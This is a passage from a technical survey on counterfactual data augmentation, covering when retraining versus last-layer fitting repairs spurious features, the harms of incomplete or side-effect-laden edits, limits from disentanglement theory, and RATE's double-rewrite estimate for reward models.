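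No single block explained the fault. Earlier blocks mostly learned to represent the spurious feature, and later blocks mostly lost information about the core feature. The spurious feature was represented at different depths in different tasks, relatively early for a watermark and relatively late for a person's gender, so there is no general rule about which layers to retrain.

Retraining only the last layer fixes more than the headline suggests. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, training the last layer on the balanced data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors caused by the faulty data. For one network on Waterbirds, the error rate was 18.2% with the faulty data and 2.1% with the balanced data, so retraining the last layer would reduce it to roughly 7%. Removing the remaining extra errors requires changes to earlier layers.

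In the reverse experiment, the first five blocks learned from balanced data and only the last layer learned from faulty data. Almost none of the fault returned in nine of the 12 combinations. Retraining the earlier blocks on balanced data may therefore make a network less likely to pick up the same fault again if someone later fine-tunes its last layer on biased data.

A middle way is to fit a new classifier to features selected from all layers, without retraining the extractor. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can discard useful information before the last layer. Their method improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

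### Direct comparisons

The experiments so far mostly vary either the data or the weights. Very few compare fine-tuning with training again from scratch on the same counterfactual data, which is the comparison a developer would most want.

Kirichenko and colleagues provide one such comparison. Image classifiers often judge an object by its texture when people would judge it by its shape. Stylized ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which software has removed the original textures and kept the labels, so its pictures are label-preserving edits. The table gives results for fitting only a new last layer and for training the whole network from scratch. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict.

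| Training pictures | Weights trained | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Edited | Last layer | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Edited | All | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Original and edited | Last layer | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Original and edited | All | 34.7% | 74.6% |

When the training set contained only edited pictures, full retraining changed the model far more than retraining the last layer alone, and Kirichenko and colleagues say it remains preferable for achieving the highest shape bias. With edited and unedited pictures together, which is the usual form of CDA, full retraining changed the model only modestly, and retraining the last layer alone achieved most of that change. The table doesn't include fine-tuning of the whole network, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of full retraining comes from updating more layers or from starting from scratch.

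Later fine-tuning can also undo a repair. Another network, trained on both original and edited pictures and then fine-tuned on the originals, had a shape bias of 20.5%, slightly below that of a network trained without any edited pictures.

The other comparison concerns language models. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) hired crowd workers to rewrite 98,583 passages to refer to people of a different gender, ethnicity or age, and trained a model to make such edits automatically. They used this model to rewrite RoBERTa's pretraining text, the labeled examples used to fine-tune it for particular tasks, both, or neither. Then they measured the flip rate on test examples rewritten by the same model, averaged over five tasks.

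| Edited data used in | Flip rate, 16 GB of pretraining text | Flip rate, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 4.75% | 4.66% |
| Pretraining only | 4.25% | 3.57% |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.08% | 3.23% |
| Both stages | 3.39% | 3.19% |

With both amounts of text, editing only the fine-tuning data reduced the flip rate slightly more than editing only the pretraining data. Editing both helped clearly with the smaller amount and hardly at all with the larger. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point in every case.

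These differences are small, and on one task fine-tuning on edited data brought no improvement in any of the four comparisons. The setting also differs from repairing a finished classifier. The two stages used different texts, and the fine-tuned models had never learned the task from unedited examples, so fine-tuning had no earlier learning of the task to undo. The results still suggest that a developer who cares about one task should edit that task's data before considering a new pretraining run.

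### What starting again costs

Pretraining a model again can take far more computation than refitting its last layer. Qian and colleagues pretrained their model on 256 graphics processors for 500,000 steps. Kirichenko and colleagues ran each of the 1.2 million edited ImageNet pictures through the network once, then fitted a last layer in minutes on one processor.

But retraining doesn't always mean starting from random weights. If the fault entered during fine-tuning, the model from before that stage is already a clean starting point. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, show how valuable such a model can be, even without new data. They subtracted the original weights of a language model from its fine-tuned weights, broke the difference down into components ordered by size, and kept only the largest:

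$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \widetilde W = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

In all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks, some choice of $k$ reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68%, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. Finding the best $k$ requires test data with group labels, so a developer without them might do worse. When a training stage has taught a model only the shortcut, the best repair is to undo that stage. In a further test, every negative film review in the fine-tuning data carried a marker, and the model learned little beyond the marker. Discarding components then simply returned the model to its original state, which raised accuracy on a balanced test from about 51% to 87%.

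Faults from earlier stages are harder to undo, and OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's goblins through an instruction instead of starting again.

Training a classifier as small as the PadChest one from scratch takes so few resources that fine-tuning saves almost nothing, and making the counterfactual X-rays takes far more. For a large model, it makes sense to first fine-tune on a mix of counterfactual and ordinary examples, then measure the flip rate on edits from a different source. If the model still relies on the feature, the developer can return to the last checkpoint from before the faulty data and train from there on the corrected set.

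## What happens when the edits cover only some of the features that matter?

Editors who rewrite examples tend to make the same few kinds of change. Joshi and He show why this is a problem using an example about children eating a pizza, where changing "eating" to "drinking" turns an entailment into a contradiction. If all the edits in a dataset swap verbs, a classifier can get the labels right by comparing verbs alone, and the edits don't train it to compare numbers. Given "The three children near the lady are eating something", it predicts entailment because the verbs match, although the lady has only two children. A classifier trained on ordinary examples might have learned to compare the numbers too.

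### An unedited core feature looks spurious

The linear model fails in the same way once it has a second core feature. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be core features and $x_s$ a spurious one, each with a mean of $y$ and a variance of 1 among examples with label $y$. The editors subtract $2y$ from $x_1$ and change the label to $-y$, but do not change $x_2$.

In the originals, $x_2$ agrees with the label on average. In the edited copies it has kept its old value while the label has changed, so it disagrees. With one copy per original, the two halves cancel:

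$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,\text{label}) = \tfrac12(+1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0.$$

The same calculation holds for $x_s$, and the covariances of $x_2$ and $x_s$ with $x_1$ also cancel. Least squares therefore gives both $x_2$ and $x_s$ a weight of zero, and the edited data contains no evidence that one of them was worth keeping.

| Training data | Weights on $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_s$ | Accuracy, original link | Accuracy, $x_s$ pure noise | Accuracy, link reversed |
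|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 96% | 88% | 72% |
| Edits to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Edits to $x_1$ only | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The incomplete edits help if the spurious feature predicts the opposite label once the model is in use. If the feature merely stops predicting the label, they do more harm than good.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 concerns this milder case. Let $\mu_{r1}$ hold the means of the core features that the editors change, and let $m = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$. The proposition assumes that all variances are 1 and that the mean vectors of the core and spurious features both have length 1, so the two sets are equally informative in training. In use, the spurious features are noise. The error is the average squared difference between a model's output and that of an ideal model, which uses every core feature and no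 spurious one. According to the proposition, incomplete edits produce a larger error than no augmentation if

$$m < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767.$$

The published proof omits a term, however. The edited and unedited core features are correlated with each other because both follow the label. With that correlation included, the error after incomplete edits is

$$\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)},$$

compared with $1/6$ for the original data, and the threshold falls to $m = 1/2$. Fan and colleagues compare the same classifiers by the angle between their weights and the ideal ones, and under these assumptions their formula also gives a threshold of 1/2.

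Augmentation is worse than no augmentation when the editors change less than half of the core signal. It removes the spurious features, but it also removes every core feature that the editors left alone, and in this case losing those core features hurts more than removing the spurious ones helps. Fan and colleagues' formula also implies that the threshold is lower when the spurious features are stronger, because removing them helps more.

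### Training on one kind of edit

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the human edits to SNLI into types, such as replacing single words, inserting words, or changing a number. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited pairs of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each figure is an average over five random seeds.

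| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

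Training on word replacements or insertions helped most on edits of the same type. Training on insertions lowered performance by 7 points on word replacements and 14 on negation, though the negation test has only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements hurt performance less on other types of edit, probably because phrase replacements are a broad category that includes many single-word changes.

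In the table, word replacements appear to hurt performance on the other five types, including numbers, as the pizza example predicts, but this result depends on which examples were in the training sets. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, training on word replacements beat training on unedited data on all six tests, scoring 72.4% against 69.1% on numbers. The harm from insertions was more stable, with a score of 57.8% against 66.8% on negation.

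The harm also depends on how much of the training set is edited. When only a tenth of a larger set of 7,000 pairs was edited, the classifier trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negation, the same as the baseline. It could still learn to use the features that the editors had ignored, because those features helped predict the labels of the unedited examples. It could also learn to use spurious features from those examples in the same way.

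Joshi and He ran a similar test on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 683 edited examples in a training set of 9,427. Edits to negation raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases by 2 to 3 points. Word replacements improved accuracy on all five tests, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. So a narrow set of edits does not always do harm, and some kinds of edit help much more than others.

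Adding more edits of the same kinds has limited value. On MNLI, the inference dataset with more varied sources, edited data gave better results than the same amount of unedited data only up to about 2,000 examples. After that, unedited examples kept adding new core features, while the editors mostly repeated the same kinds of edits. The stronger classifier, RoBERTa, also benefited less. Using edited instead of unedited data raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. This is a plausible explanation for the negative result that Huang and colleagues had found with RoBERTa.

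Sentiment classifiers can have the same problem. Fan and colleagues found that RoBERTa made more mistakes on reviews with complicated sentence structure after training on edited data. One review called a film predictable, then praised its style and depth after a "but". The classifier trained on originals gave this review a 99% probability of being positive, while the one trained on edits narrowly classified it as negative. Minimal edits usually change words and leave sentence structure unchanged, so structure behaves like the untouched $x_2$.

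### Biases that editors introduce

Editors can also create or strengthen a spurious correlation. The easiest way to make a sentence contradict another is often to insert "not". If editors do this often enough, "not" becomes a sign of contradiction, even in examples where it has nothing to do with the answer.

Joshi and He found that contradiction was already the most common label among SNLI pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, and that the edits increased its share. They then tested classifiers on pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Accuracy fell from 57.5% with unedited training data to 49.6% with edited data on one such test, and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar drop and suspected the same cause.

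The edits also strengthened a bias about shared words. When more than 90% of the words in the second sentence appear in the first, the label is usually entailment, and the edits made this pattern more common. It is unclear how much this changed the classifiers. On HANS, a test that includes many pairs with shared words but no entailment, they scored below 10% on those pairs whether they were trained with or without the edited data.

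### Removing one spurious feature and leaving another

Label-preserving edits do not take weight away from core features, but their coverage can be incomplete too, because the data may contain spurious features that nobody has edited. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied this with UrbanCars, the task of telling city cars from country cars. In their training set, the background and a nearby object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. They tried several corrections, including Group DRO with labels for one or both of these features. The table shows how many points accuracy fell below its level on ordinary pictures when one or both features were misleading.

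| Features labeled for Group DRO | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one feature more than doubled the damage from the other. The evidence that edits increase the damage from other features is weaker. A method that edited the pictures eliminated the drop from misleading objects and increased the drop from misleading backgrounds only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. On ImageNet, removing textures made a classifier slightly more likely to take a watermark as a sign of a cardboard carton, a difference of about three of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set.

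A theory by Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why such trade-offs happen. It uses logistic regression, where a feature that matches the label with probability $\rho$ contributes

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

to the score, for the right answer if it agrees with the label and against it if it misleads. Features that the edits have made uninformative contribute nothing. The classifier is right when the total is positive.

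Suppose the core feature matches the label 80% of the time ($s = 1.4$), the background 95% ($s = 2.9$) and a watermark 90% ($s = 2.2$). These are the totals for pictures whose core feature is correct:

| Features edited | Only the watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| Background | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Background and watermark | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Before the correction, the classifier got these pictures right because the background happened to outweigh the misleading watermark. Editing the background removes that effect, so the classifier now gets them wrong. The worst case still improves, and Alavi proves that in this model it never gets worse as the edits cover more features.

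The watermark contributes 2.2 throughout, so the accuracy gap can grow without the model giving the remaining feature more weight. Changing the watermark would shift the score by the same amount on average as before, but it would change the decision more often, raising the flip rate. In least squares, though, the weights do change. With one core and two spurious features, removing one of the spurious features raises both remaining weights from 1/4 to 1/3.

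Alavi confirmed the pattern on bird photographs with a misleading background, a misleading watermark, or both. Editing only the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Editing only the watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with background edits, 85.8% with watermark edits, and 98.2% with both.

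The losses can be much larger. In a test with eight artificial features added to pictures of cats and dogs, editing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. The network had learned little about the animals themselves, so it had little else to use.

Something similar may happen with social biases in language models. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four corrections to ten models, each aimed at stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession. The model's overall score became significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on a bias that the correction had not targeted. That score combines stereotyping with the ability to recognise sensible sentences, so some of the decline is probably general damage to the model rather than increased stereotyping. None of the four methods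 retrained a model on counterfactual data.

### Ways to cover more features

Using more kinds of edit is the most direct remedy. Joshi and He began with insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and training with all the types gave higher accuracy than training on unedited data. A few edits of each type may therefore work better than many edits of one type.

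Fan and colleagues instead kept the existing edits and changed the training objective. They penalised solutions that worked only on the originals or only on the edits, as well as differences within a pair that did not affect the prediction. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 1.7 points on MNLI and 1.4 points on outside reviews. The gains reached 5 to 6 points with automatically generated edits, which left more room for improvement.

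Label-changing edits train the model to ignore every feature the editors leave alone, including spurious features nobody has noticed. A developer can also use label-preserving edits, which let the model keep using core features nobody has listed, along with any spurious features the editors miss. These edits are safer when the core features are numerous and hard to name, as in natural language inference, provided that someone can list the main spurious ones.

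Developers may not have to be very selective about which features they edit. Alavi trained inference classifiers on MNLI with 12 kinds of rewriting that should not affect the label. Using all 12 gave 64.7% on HANS, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training and at most 62.8% when an automatic method chose among them. Developers may not need to edit every spurious feature either. In Alavi's model, every group is classified correctly once the core feature outweighs all the remaining spurious features combined, so a developer can start with the strongest spurious features and stop once that happens.

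Bad edits reduce accuracy more when the edits cover only some of the features that matter. When Alavi edited only the backgrounds and put a bird of the wrong class into 5% of the training pictures without changing the label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. When both features were edited, accuracy was 85.9% even with 10% of the pictures wrong.

Software can help list the features that matter. *UNMASK* had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI, kept ten that predicted a label, and removed each from test sentences to see whether a model's predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six, so a list made for one model may not suit another. The effect of each pattern is uncertain, however, because the edits often removed several at once. Correcting BERT for all the confirmed patterns together raised its accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, although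 the correction used reweighting and a second model instead of edited examples.

A single search for spurious features can miss one that another hides. Li and colleagues found that after one pass through the UrbanCars data, a network's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. A method that looks for spurious features early in training would mostly find the background. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports the same limitation in its own measure, which cannot detect a spurious feature the network learns after another.

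This is a reason to search again after each retraining, as Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation does. Alavi's procedure tests a set of candidate edits, retrains on those that change the model's score more than irrelevant edits do, and repeats until no edit passes that test. With eight spurious features in the cat and dog pictures, changing one rarely altered the decision because the others outweighed it. A test based on how often the decision flipped found nothing in three of five runs, while one based on the change in score found all eight features.

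There is less evidence that the later rounds are useful. In one run on the bird photographs, the watermark turned up only in the second round, after the background had been corrected, but most searches found everything in the first. The quality of the edits mattered more. On UrbanCars, the procedure reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% with exact edits and averaged 72.0% with edits from an image generator, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training. Across the datasets, only 14% to 43% of the generator's accepted edits changed the background to the other type.

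## What happens when the new feature cannot be changed without changing others?

An edit can change the spurious feature as intended and still spoil the example by also changing a feature the model should use. Occasional side effects of this kind add noise, but a consistent one is worse because the model learns the same error from every edited example.

### Why features change together

The training data may lack some combinations of features. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues built a set of coloured handwritten digits in which every digit from 0 to 4 was thin and every digit from 5 to 9 was thick. The pictures include no thick 3, for example, so a program that learns to edit from them has no evidence that thickness and shape can vary separately. The PadChest set also lacks some combinations.

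One feature may also cause the other. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) give the example that age turns hair grey, so a realistic edit that makes someone older may need to make their hair greyer too. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) calls an edit causal if it carries the change over to related features, and non-causal if it changes only the target.

Whether an edit should change other features along with the new one depends on the label. Suppose a classifier for grey hair relies on wrinkles. The useful edit adds wrinkles and leaves the hair brown, since wrinkled people with brown hair exist and the label stays correct. But an edit that switches the view of a chest X-ray also has to adjust the outline of the heart, or the label "normal" might no longer be true.

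The editing program may change two features together even though they can vary separately. Bender and colleagues describe image editors that have a single direction of change for each classifier. When such an editor changes hair colour, it may also change the person's gender, because the two are correlated in the pictures. Some men are blond, and dyeing someone's hair does not change their gender, so the fault lies in the editor.

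### A side effect in the linear model

Joshi and He's linear model shows what such edits do to a classifier. As before, the core feature $x_r$ and the spurious feature $x_s$ both have mean $y$ and variance 1 among examples with label $y$. A label-preserving edit subtracts $2y$ from $x_s$. Now suppose it also subtracts $2ky$ from $x_r$, which moves the core feature a fraction $k$ of the way to the other class. With one edited copy per original,

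$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_r,y) = 1-k, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_s,y) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_r,x_s) = k.$$

The variance of $x_r$ is $2-2k+2k^2$ and that of $x_s$ is still 2, so least squares gives

$$w_r = \frac{2(1-k)}{4-4k+3k^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{-k(1-k)}{4-4k+3k^2}.$$

| Side effect $k$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Accuracy, original link | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
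| 1/4 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 81% | 87% |
| 1/2 | 0.36 | −0.09 | 77% | 89% |
| 3/4 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 72% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The core weight falls because the edited copies keep their label while the core feature moves towards the other class. At $k = 1$, positive and negative examples have the same distribution, so the features no longer predict the label. Changing the labels of the copies would not help, because the copies would then look just like the originals and the weights would return to $(1/3, 1/3)$.

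The negative spurious weight is an over-correction. At $k = 1/2$, positive examples average $(1, 1)$ before the edit and $(0, -1)$ after it, while negative examples average $(-1, -1)$ before and $(0, 1)$ after. Among the edited copies, the core feature does not help predict the label, and a low spurious feature indicates a positive label. Least squares uses this pattern, even though the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label in the full dataset. A developer who checked only that correlation would conclude that the augmentation had worked.

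The over-correction helps if the link reverses after deployment and hurts if it stays the same. A developer who knew $k$ could avoid the over-correction by adding fewer edited copies. At $k = 1/2$, making the copies 38% of the data instead of half gives weights of about $(0.38, 0)$. But developers rarely know the size of a side effect, and it probably varies between examples.

Auditing with the same faulty edits would also be misleading. At $k = 1/2$, they would change the good model's score by 0.5, even though that model, with weights $(0.5, 0)$, ignores the spurious feature. They would change the over-corrected model's score by only 0.18, so the worse model would look better.

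### Learning to edit from correlated data

Many image-editing models learn from the same data they are meant to correct. A generator must represent two features separately before it can change one without the other, but its training pictures mostly show them together. As Reddy and colleagues point out, counterfactuals get harder to generate as the features become more closely linked, which is also when they are most needed to train a classifier.

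*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, a later paper from the same group, measures the strength of the link. Two features are confounded when a common cause affects both. For features $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, the paper defines the amount of confounding in terms of how far their observed relationship differs from the one an intervention would produce, and shows that it equals

$$2\,I(Z_i;Z_j) = 2\sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\,\log\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}.$$

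Here $P(u,v)$ is the probability that the two features take the values $u$ and $v$ together, and $P(u)$ and $P(v)$ are their separate probabilities. The sum $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero exactly when the features are independent. Perfect edits make the features independent, but pasting together patches of different pictures does not, because each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour.

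The result assumes that features are correlated only because they share common causes, so no feature affects another. It therefore doesn't apply to age and grey hair, because age causes hair to grey. The result also assumes that the features can be recovered exactly from the image, which is difficult when they are correlated in the data.

In practice, the generators learned from the few examples that broke the link. Reddy and colleagues' method works like this for a set in which most 7s are red and most red digits are 7s:

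1. Collect the rare red digits that are not 7s and the common red 7s.
2. Train a network to turn pictures from the rare set into pictures that look like the common set. The colour is the same in both, so the network should learn to change only the digit.
3. Apply the network to digits of other colours, which produces 7s that are not red.

To discourage side effects, two further networks penalise the generator, one if the digit stays the same and the other if the colour changes. On digits with coloured backgrounds, where digit and colours matched 95% of the time, the added pictures raised accuracy from 43.3% to 92.4%. On photographs of blond men, 10,000 added pictures raised accuracy from 70.6% to 79.6%. Some of the gain may come from an extra term in the classifier's loss that pulled together its outputs for pictures of the same class.

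The later paper trained its conditional generators only on the examples that broke the link. The table gives accuracy on test pictures without the link:

| Training method | Coloured digits | Digits on coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| CycleGAN edits | 68.8% | 46.3% | 34.7% | 90.5% |
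| Conditional GAN | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
| Conditional diffusion model | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

A GAN trains one network to make pictures and another to tell them from real ones, and CycleGAN is a version that translates between two sets of pictures. On all four tasks, the classifier did worse with edits from either generator than with no edits, while the diffusion model beat reweighting. With a few counterexamples, a good generator can therefore improve a classifier more than reweighting can, but it still needs those counterexamples. The digit sets had none for thickness, so no generator could have learned from them what a thick 3 looks like.

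Some generators are designed to account for the source of the bias. In *Counterfactual Augmentation for Multimodal Learning Under Presentation Bias*, Lin, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) consider systems that learn from users' reactions. Users react mostly to items that an earlier model recommended, so a new model, which may use features the earlier one lacked, has few labels for other items. Lin and colleagues train a GAN to fill in the missing labels instead of editing the inputs.

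An ordinary GAN would make the invented labels resemble the observed ones, which come mostly from recommended items. Lin and colleagues therefore use separate discriminators (networks that classify labels as real or invented) for recommended and other items. On Airbnb listings, with 90% of the labels removed for items the earlier model rated low, this raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.4%, compared with 86.0% for reweighting and 88.5% for training with all the labels. The method requires a record of what the earlier model recommended and some labels for items it did not recommend.

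### What observed images cannot determine

More unlabeled images would not solve the problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied methods meant to give each factor behind an image its own internal variable. They proved that, even if the true factors are independent, infinitely many other sets of variables fit the images equally well but mix every factor into every variable.

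Rotation gives a simple example. If $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables, then so are

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

A generator built on the second pair could produce exactly the same images as one built on $a$ and $b$, but changing one variable in the second pair would change both factors.

The theorem applies to learning without labels and without prior assumptions about the model or the data. Real images may have structure that a suitable method could exploit, so Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels.

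Factors are harder to separate when they are correlated. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and height. A generator with an independent variable for each would produce too many short people with large feet. They prove that when the true factors are correlated, a generator with independent variables can match the data perfectly only by mixing the factors. The proof assumes a smooth, reversible mapping between factors and variables. In one experiment with 180 models, even the one with the best separation score mixed an object's size with the viewing angle.

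A feature that cannot be changed without changing others is a problem for editors that assume features are independent. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), for example, splits an image's representation into a causal part and a spurious part and assumes the two are independent. But when a developer discovers a spurious feature, it is usually correlated with the causal features in the training data.

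Labels for every factor would still leave some questions open. Pan and Bareinboim describe an invented population in which 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair, and ask how likely a young man without grey hair is to have it if an edit makes him old. At least three explanations fit the population exactly:

| Explanation | Chance of grey hair after the edit |
|---|---|
| Grey hair in youth and in old age are independent | 40% |
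| People who are grey when young stay grey, and some others turn grey with age | 25% |
| A hidden factor affects both age and hair, and age itself has no effect | 0% |

They prove that a counterfactual image distribution is almost never computable from observed images and labels alone. Knowing which features affect which others narrows the possibilities but is not enough to determine the distribution. In this example, knowing that age affects hair excludes the last explanation but not the other two. Unlabeled features cause the same problem, because two generators can fit the same images even if ageing a face changes whether it smiles in one but not in the other. These proofs assume that the labeled features take a finite number of values and can be read from the image without error.

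Pan and Bareinboim propose a weaker requirement, in which the user lists the features that matter and the edited images only have to keep those features within the range that the data and the causal relationships allow. For the young man, that range is 25% to 50% for grey hair, while his gender has to stay the same. A developer still has to supply the causal relationships. Realistic causal editing may also lose some of the original's identity, since *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between preserving that identity and following the causal model.

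The difference between 25% and 40% may not matter for augmentation, because ordinary training averages over examples, and under either explanation 40% of all the young people would have grey hair after the edit. It matters more when auditing how a classifier would treat one particular man. Whether age affects hair at all does matter for training, because under the hidden-factor explanation only 20% would have grey hair.

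### Rewriting twice

Rewriting text with a language model can also change features other than the intended one. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, even when told to change only the sentiment. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use a second rewrite to cancel such errors when measuring how much a reward model relies on a feature.

Let $R$ be the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ a rewrite of the response $y$ that sets the feature to $w$. For a response that has the feature ($w = 1$), the obvious estimate of the feature's effect compares the original with a version that lacks it:

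$$R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)).$$

RATE replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite that restores the feature:

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)).$$

Both texts have now been through GPT-4o, so neither has the typos.

To test this, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant raised the reward to −5.6, and rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the reward at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the initial vowel, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives zero. Across all the reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the share of typos rose, while the single-rewrite estimate became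 increasingly wrong. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewrite's side effects must follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the feature, and they must add to the reward without interacting with the feature. Correcting typos fits the first assumption well.

RATE corrects for changes that an editor makes whichever way it edits the feature, but not for side effects that change with the feature. These side effects can come from a causal link, missing combinations of features or a joint representation. For example, an editor that makes hair greyer when it makes a face older will probably make the hair darker again when it makes the face younger. The second edit then undoes the side effect along with the intended change, and the comparison attributes both to age. The same problem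 arises in the linear model if reversing the edit also restores the core feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewriting to build their test pairs, and one of their examples shows this limit. The short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The longer one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information and more technical language. A second rewrite would not cancel these differences, because they come with the added length. A preference for the longer answer could therefore be due to any of them.

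RATE measures reliance, but the same precaution could improve training data. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the losing response, so a reward model could have learned to penalize GPT-4o's style along with the targeted feature. Having GPT-4o rewrite the winning response too would remove that difference. Crome's tied pairs avoid the problem because they match unedited responses with unrelated prompts.

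### Separate directions, human checks and new data

Bender and colleagues' disentangled autoencoder, whose repairs of image classifiers came up earlier, addresses joint representation directly, by giving hair colour and gender separate directions in a pretrained model's representation. Where labels are available, it finds the directions by solving

$$\min_{\Omega}\;\lVert Z\Omega - S\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Omega^\top\Omega = I,$$

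where each row of $Z$ represents one image, $S$ holds the labels, and the columns of $\Omega$ are the directions. The constraint keeps the directions at right angles to each other.

The separation comes partly from these labels and partly from the pretrained model, which was trained on many pictures outside the faulty dataset. For the synthetic pictures, Bender and colleagues trained the underlying model on the known factors, an advantage that a developer with real data would not have. If hair colour and gender matched in every labeled picture, their columns in $S$ would be identical, and the calculation could not determine which direction belonged to which feature. The method also does not guarantee that the edited combination of features is realistic. It does not model causes, so it would age a face without determining what should happen to the hair.

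People can supply some of the missing knowledge. A radiologist knows that the AP view makes the heart look larger, even if the training set doesn't show it. Bender and colleagues also compared pictures from before and after an edit, which helped them understand what their directions meant. Software had named two of the directions "bin" and "travelling", but the pictures showed that both changed the body of the railway car, which is relevant to its class.

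Reber and colleagues point out that people reading rewritten texts are better at confirming the intended change than at finding unintended ones, and they suggest a numerical check as well. If a rewrite changes only the target feature, rewriting the text back should restore the original distribution of rewards. In their test on chatbot responses it did not, which revealed side effects. This check would not detect a side effect that the second rewrite undoes.

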